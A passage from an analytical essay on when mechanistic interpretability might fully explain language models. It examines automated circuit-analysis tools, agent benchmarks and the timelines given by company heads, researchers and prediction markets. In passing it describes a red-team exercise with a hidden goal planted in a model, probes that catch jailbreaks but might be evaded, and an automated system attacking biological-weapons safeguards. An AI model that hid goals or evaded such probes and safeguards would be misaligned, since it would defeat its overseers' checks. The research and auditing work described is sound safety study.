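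The program found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas and Austin. Suppressing that group generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the right answer more likely. But this is an easy case, because the annotating model was given the question and could have guessed that Texas would matter, and because researchers had already worked out the mechanism. On arithmetic, the program's labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. The program also doesn't account for which layer a feature is in or how features influence each other.

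Patel and colleagues then used the program to look for something new. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water. The model seemed to be planning to name a river, and it continued with "of the Flathead River". Grouping 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while running the program costs about $50 for graphs pruned as heavily as these (own arithmetic, not counting the ratings). The two discoveries can't be compared with Anthropic's one-quarter figure, because the ten graphs were selected for being surprising and nobody judged the other 990.

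*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* includes more experimental checks. Its program groups features by how they respond to a small set of related prompts. The researchers ran 45,596 tests on Gemma-2-2B in which they swapped one entity for another. They report that the labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four areas of factual knowledge they studied.

AI agents have also begun to design and run such experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits whose correct explanations were known because researchers had built the networks from short programs. The researchers had then retrained the networks to look more natural. For each part of a circuit, the agent observed its activations, proposed an explanation, and wrote code to test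 it by intervening on that part. If the test refuted the explanation, the agent tried again.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role for each part | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the written explanation (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

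The result in the first row is weaker than it looks, because there were only five types of role and always choosing the most common one would score 44% (own arithmetic). The written explanations are closer to what researchers need, and their best score was 0.59. The circuits also had only two parts on average. If an agent had an independent 79% chance of getting each part right, it would explain all of a ten-part circuit correctly about 9% of the time, and all of a circuit with 26 attention heads about 0.2% of the time (own arithmetic).

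The agents did fairly well on one circuit from a real model, the circuit Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. But the agents didn't have to find the circuit, because Khan and colleagues had given it to them. When a circuit appears in a published paper, an agent might also remember the answer instead of working it out.

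Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations. The failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run and questions the agent left unresolved. They conclude that reliable validation is still the main obstacle. Their results don't show how quickly agents are improving, because they tested four models at about the same time. Running the same benchmark on several generations of models would show the rate of improvement.

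### How automation would change the dates

A one-time efficiency gain brings a date forward without changing the slope. If a new method cut the budget needed for dictionary training by a factor of 100, the gain would equal 2.9 years of fivefold annual budget growth. The published fit would still never reach 1%, but the straight line would reach it after about 6 years instead of 9, and the power law without a floor after about 32 instead of 35 (own arithmetic).

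Repeated efficiency gains would change the slope. If AI researchers doubled the efficiency of dictionary training each year and budgets grew fivefold each year, effective compute would grow tenfold a year. The straight-line extrapolation would then give 6.5 years and the power law about 25 (own arithmetic). AI researchers would have to find a different kind of dictionary to remove the floor in OpenAI's fit.

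Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both suggest building dictionaries as a mixture of experts, in which each activation goes to only a small part of the dictionary. Ideally, compute per token would stay constant as the dictionary grew, so total compute would grow as n^0.65 instead of n^1.65. Dictionaries could then grow from 16 million latents to a trillion in about 4.5 years instead of about 11, if compute grows fivefold a year (own arithmetic). Any real design would gain less, because choosing the right part takes compute too, and the number of training tokens would eventually have to grow faster than n^0.65.

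OpenAI's formulas include compute, latents and sparsity but no term for human labour, so automating the labelling and reading would not change these curves. Automation would matter more for coverage, though mostly by increasing the number of graphs that people have time to read. The share of graphs that are satisfying also depends on error nodes and on attention patterns that the basic method leaves unexplained, so even perfect grouping of features would not make a graph dominated by error nodes useful.

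The gain also depends on how much of the work remains manual. If a researcher spends 1.5 hours grouping the features in a graph and another 1.5 hours testing the result, automating the grouping entirely would let the researcher explain twice as many prompts in the same time. For a tenfold gain, automation would have to cut the three hours to 18 minutes (own arithmetic, assumed times), so it would also have to take over most of the testing, the step where Khan and colleagues' agents failed most often.

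## What dates have people given, and what do they rest on?

The best-known dates for understanding language models come from the heads of two companies that invest in interpretability. In April 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a range of 2030 to 2035. Later that year, Eric Ho of Goodfire said 2028. Neither derived his date from a progress curve, and they were predicting different things.

### Amodei's scanner

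Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its "current trajectory", will produce a "brain scan" for models within 5 to 10 years. The scan would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. Amodei gave no probability for this forecast and no detection rate at which the scan would count as reliable. Such a scan would also fall well short of complete understanding.

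The trajectory he describes is a series of successes. He writes that researchers could now identify millions of concepts in a model and trace its reasoning, neither of which they could do a year earlier. His main figure, 30 million features found out of perhaps a billion or more, indicates how much was missing but not the rate of progress. He also cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

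Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described what seems to be the same exercise in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The flaw was a hidden goal, which most of the teams eventually found. A team with access to a sparse autoencoder won, and its one member in New York finished before their teammates on the Pacific coast had started work.

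That is good evidence that the tools can help, but it concerns one planted goal in one model. Measuring a trend would require repeating the exercise with many flaws and counting how many the teams found each year. Even then, planted flaws might be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

Amodei has several interests in the outcome. He runs a company that sells language models and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and he invites readers of the essay to apply for jobs on its interpretability team. He also argues for export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years might give interpretability tools time to mature. His range of 5 to 10 years may still be right, but his argument depends on a date of roughly this kind, close enough to justify investment but later than 2026 or 2027, when he thought extremely capable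 AI might arrive.

### What happened to the 2027 goal

In the same essay, Amodei says Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". That is about three years before the earliest date in his bet. The goal and the bet are compatible if the goal refers to the models of 2027 and the bet to "even very advanced AI", or if Anthropic set a target it might well miss.

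In 2026, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with deadlines, as part of a new version of its policy for managing severe risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the goals are meant to be "ambitious but achievable". The roadmap's May 2026 version doesn't include the 2027 detection goal. In it, Anthropic mentions interpretability as part of a broader goal, due on 1 October 2026, to assess whether Claude behaves in line with the company's published principles. These assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research", and the company would check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. The roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the 2027 target.

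On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired this alignment goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, include interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately flawed models, although less extensively than it intended. None of the dated goals left on the roadmap concerns interpretability.

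Anthropic seems to have met much of the alignment goal, and it now regularly uses interpretability to examine its models. But more frequent use doesn't show how many problems the tools miss, so it doesn't show whether they can "reliably detect most" of them.

Another goal on the same roadmap had a much clearer test. Anthropic wanted an automated system that would attack its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find weaknesses. It ran the system on 8 questions against each of 3 generations of its biological weapons safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic designed and judged this test itself, but the system could have failed it. A comparable test for the 2027 goal would need a set of known problems and a required detection rate, and Amodei's essay gives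 neither.

### Ho's 2028

In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the host Sonya Huang introduced Ho as predicting that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". In a round of quick questions at the end, she asked him whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits, patterns and weights of a neural network, and in what year. Ho thought they would, and said, "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out".

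He also said the answer might not take the form of features and circuits, because it may require a new conception of the basic units of computation in a model. If so, his date depends on a discovery nobody has made yet, and the published scores for dictionaries and graphs can't measure how close that discovery is.

Ho did mention a metric earlier in the interview. He said that researchers can explain some percentage of a network by reconstructing it and extracting its concepts, and that from there "you can hill climb on that metric", meaning that they can keep improving the score step by step. He didn't say what the percentage was, how fast it had risen or why it should reach its maximum in 2028. Improving this metric might not lead to understanding in any case, because a lookup table could also reconstruct activations perfectly.

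Roelof Botha, the other host, suggested there might be an asymptote, since models keep getting more complex. Ho agreed "in some ways" but pointed out that the methods had worked on everything from toy models to DeepSeek R1. He added that language models write the descriptions of features, so the descriptions should get better as models do. These are reasons to think researchers can keep pace with larger models, but they don't give a date for complete understanding. Ho himself called the existing map partial and the technique flawed.

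Ho was more cautious in writing. In *On optimism for interpretability*, written for Goodfire, he says the timeline is uncertain, success is not guaranteed and nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain. He is optimistic because researchers can observe and alter everything inside a model, which biologists can't do with an organism, and because the field is young. He guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. Other areas of AI, such as computer vision, went from academic curiosities to major technologies within a few years once they had more resources.

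The written version is probably a better guide to what Ho believes. Just before the quick questions, he joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong his predictions had been, although he also told the hosts to hold him to 2028. Huang joked that 2028 would be "just in time for your next round of funding". Ho's company depends on customers, recruits and investors who think the problem is solvable, and Anthropic had already invested in it.

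### Researchers who give no date

Nanda used to hope that researchers might understand everything important in a model. He helped produce one of the most complete explanations to date, which shows how a small network uses Fourier transforms to do modular addition. But in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because models had turned out to be too messy. He saw no realistic way to explain so much of a model that the unexplained part would be too small to contain deception.

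The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that in five or ten years people might understand models roughly as well as they now understand living organisms. They would know a good deal about how models work, but a full account would still be very far off, if it ever came. Nanda called this "a great summary", which is the closest he comes to giving a date. Wiblin's range covers about the same years as Amodei's bet.

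Nanda and Amodei disagree less than this suggests. Nanda doesn't think interpretability can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he expects it to be useful for testing and monitoring models, and Amodei's scanner only has to be highly likely to find problems. Nanda describes his change of view as a move from a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". He has a less obvious commercial interest in his view than Ho has, though he was also explaining his team's choice of research. He was also giving up a hope on which he had built much of his earlier work, which makes his view more credible.

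His example of a useful tool also shows why a high score isn't enough to predict when a tool will be reliable. Wiblin had read that linear probes, simple classifiers, detected harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but less impressive than it sounded. The probes detected harmful requests from users, including ones disguised by new kinds of jailbreak, not harmful intentions in the model. People had also had little opportunity to try to defeat the probes, and the success rate might fall once they tried.

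In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 30 November 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made official its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probes, and design new ones only when those fail. It still sees a place for research led by curiosity, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task to validate the findings.

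In a talk the next day, Nanda (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025) cited as an example the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, because adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

The programme sets no date for complete understanding, which it no longer pursues. But it does affect forecasts that extend the existing curves, because they assume continuing effort. A team that judges its work by proxy tasks has less reason to keep measuring unexplained variance or graph coverage, and Google DeepMind wants other researchers to follow its example. The effect may be gradual, since Google still released the large Gemma Scope 2 suite of dictionaries in 2025.

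Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious goal of full understanding and gives no date either. He thinks it will be hard and might be impossible, but that the benefits would justify the attempt. One of his arguments is that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of model. Without setting a timetable, he proposes first making a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, from 2018, then using the lessons from that work to do the same for GPT-2.

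Like Ho, Gao wants researchers to work towards better scores on their metrics. But every technique still scores zero on the strictest metrics, so there is no upward trend to extend. A commenter who shares his view suggested that a line of research should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The ten years is how long a funder should be willing to wait, not a forecast of when the research will succeed.

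### What the betting markets ask

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. A question's price, shown as a percentage, can serve as the traders' joint estimate of its probability. Several questions are about interpretability, but the three discussed below don't give a usable date for complete understanding.

The busiest of the three, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…*, stood at 26% on 9 May 2026, with 789 traders. It resolves positively if the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky personally judges that someone has found a pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, because programmers could represent such facts long before 2006. Finding that a model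 has learned a familiar statistical method, such as linear regression, doesn't count either. An explanation of how models manage to talk like people would come closer.

The question asks for far less than complete understanding, because one unfamiliar pattern would be enough. A full account of a current model would presumably contain at least one such pattern, so traders who trust Yudkowsky to judge fairly shouldn't put the chance of a full account by the end of 2026 above the market price of 26%. That price doesn't apply to 2028 or 2035.

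A second question is closer to the subject but badly designed. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% on 19 April 2026, with eight traders and a closing date in 2055. Under its rules, it resolves positively once researchers broadly agree that they fully understand GPT-2's internal operations, and otherwise it stays open. The title refers to a percentage already solved, but the rules describe an event that may or may not happen, so the price doesn't mean that researchers understand a third of GPT-2. As a commenter pointed out, the question's author probably can't learn what he wants to know from the price.

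The third question has resolved, so its forecast can be compared with the outcome. In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) asked what percentage of them a public table would list as having existing work from before 2025. When the question opened in July 2023, the table listed 12 problems, or 6%. In September 2024, the forecast was 23%, or 46 problems. The final figure was 14%, or about 28 problems (own arithmetic).

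With only a few months to go, the traders expected a count well over 1.5 times what the table eventually showed. There were only eight traders, and the count depended on someone updating the table, so the miss is weak evidence that people overestimate progress in general. "Existing work" is also a much lower standard than "solved", despite the title. At the pace of those 17 months, every problem would have some existing work in about 2040 (own arithmetic), but many could still be unsolved.

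### Percentages without a derivation

Other people have tried to estimate how much researchers already understand, which would at least give a forecast a starting point. Their estimates range from almost nothing to effectively everything.

The most optimistic claim came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Responding to calls for AI safety guidelines, it told the US president in a 2023 briefing, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Nanda publicly called this false, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate, acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true.

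Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount this episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Their own guess is that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what is needed to deal with the big problems in AI. They also note that the engineers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could say exactly what every number in it meant. They put interpretability of language models at less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, and add that this "is not a calculated figure".

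The range from 1/50 to 1/5,000 spans a factor of 100, and the endpoint it is measured against is a judgment about usefulness. If progress doubled every year, the field would need about 6 years starting from 1/50 and 12 starting from 1/5,000 (own arithmetic). Yudkowsky and Soares give no growth rate, and they find it hard to see interpretability ever catching up at its current pace. Their guess also supports the book's argument that nobody can safely build superhuman AI soon, just as Andreessen Horowitz's claim supported a case against regulation.

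Longterm Wiki's *Interpretability Coverage* estimates that researchers could explain 8% to 12% of frontier models' behaviour in 2025, with a median of 10%. It shows no calculation, and the works it lists as sources are about dictionaries for particular models. The 10% doesn't follow from its other numbers either. For GPT-4, it compares the 16 million latents found with an estimated 1 to 10 billion needed, which would be 0.16% to 1.6%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the corresponding range is 3.4% to 34% (own arithmetic).

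From this starting point, Longterm Wiki projects coverage of 15% to 25% in 2025–2026, with "high" confidence. For 2029–2030, its projections range from under 20% if there are fundamental limits to 75% in the optimistic case. The steady projection assumes that coverage rises about 15 percentage points every two years. Nobody has measured coverage in this sense for a frontier model, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and no measurement in 2026 could show that the first projection was wrong.

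Another claim is that researchers understand less than 5% of the computation in frontier models and that safety applications are three to seven years away. Neither estimate seems to have a published derivation. Longterm Wiki also gives "under 5%", but for the state of the field in 2022 and 2023, so the two accounts conflict unless they measure different things.

A time range can change meaning as people repeat it. Longterm Wiki quotes the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, as writing that "AI companies project" that it could take 5 to 10 years to reliably understand model internals. The Federation probably took the range from Amodei's essay, which gives the same figures and also compares them with the possible arrival of human-level AI by 2027. Longterm Wiki then gives 2029–2035 as the period in which researchers would achieve "interpretability coverage". If the range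 did come from Amodei, it began as one executive's bet on a diagnostic tool, was then presented as an industry projection about understanding models, and finally became a date for covering their behaviour.

### Which dates cite measurements

Only one of the dated statements below, the market on Nanda's list, refers to a series of measurements that anyone could have extended. Those measurements were counts of the problems that someone had worked on.

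| Statement | Endpoint | Date | Measured series cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 | A reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI | 2030–2035 | None; recent results and one count of features |
| Amodei, April 2025, as a goal for Anthropic | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | By 2027 | None |
| Ho on the Sequoia Capital podcast, 2025 | "Figure it all out" | 2028 | None; mentions a reconstruction metric without values |
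| Anthropic, May 2026 | Alignment assessments include interpretability findings | 1 October 2026; goal retired on 19 October | None |
| Manifold, 26% in May 2026 | One pattern unfamiliar in 2006 | End of 2026 | None |
| Manifold, 33% in April 2026 | Researchers agree that they fully understand GPT-2 | Market closes in 2055 | None |
| Longterm Wiki | From under 20% to 75% of behaviour explained | 2029–2030 | None; starts from an estimate with no calculation |
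| Circulating claim | Safety applications | In three to seven years | None |
| Manifold, 23% in September 2024 | Share of 200 open problems with existing work | Start of 2025; outcome 14% | Yes, a public count that began at 12 problems |
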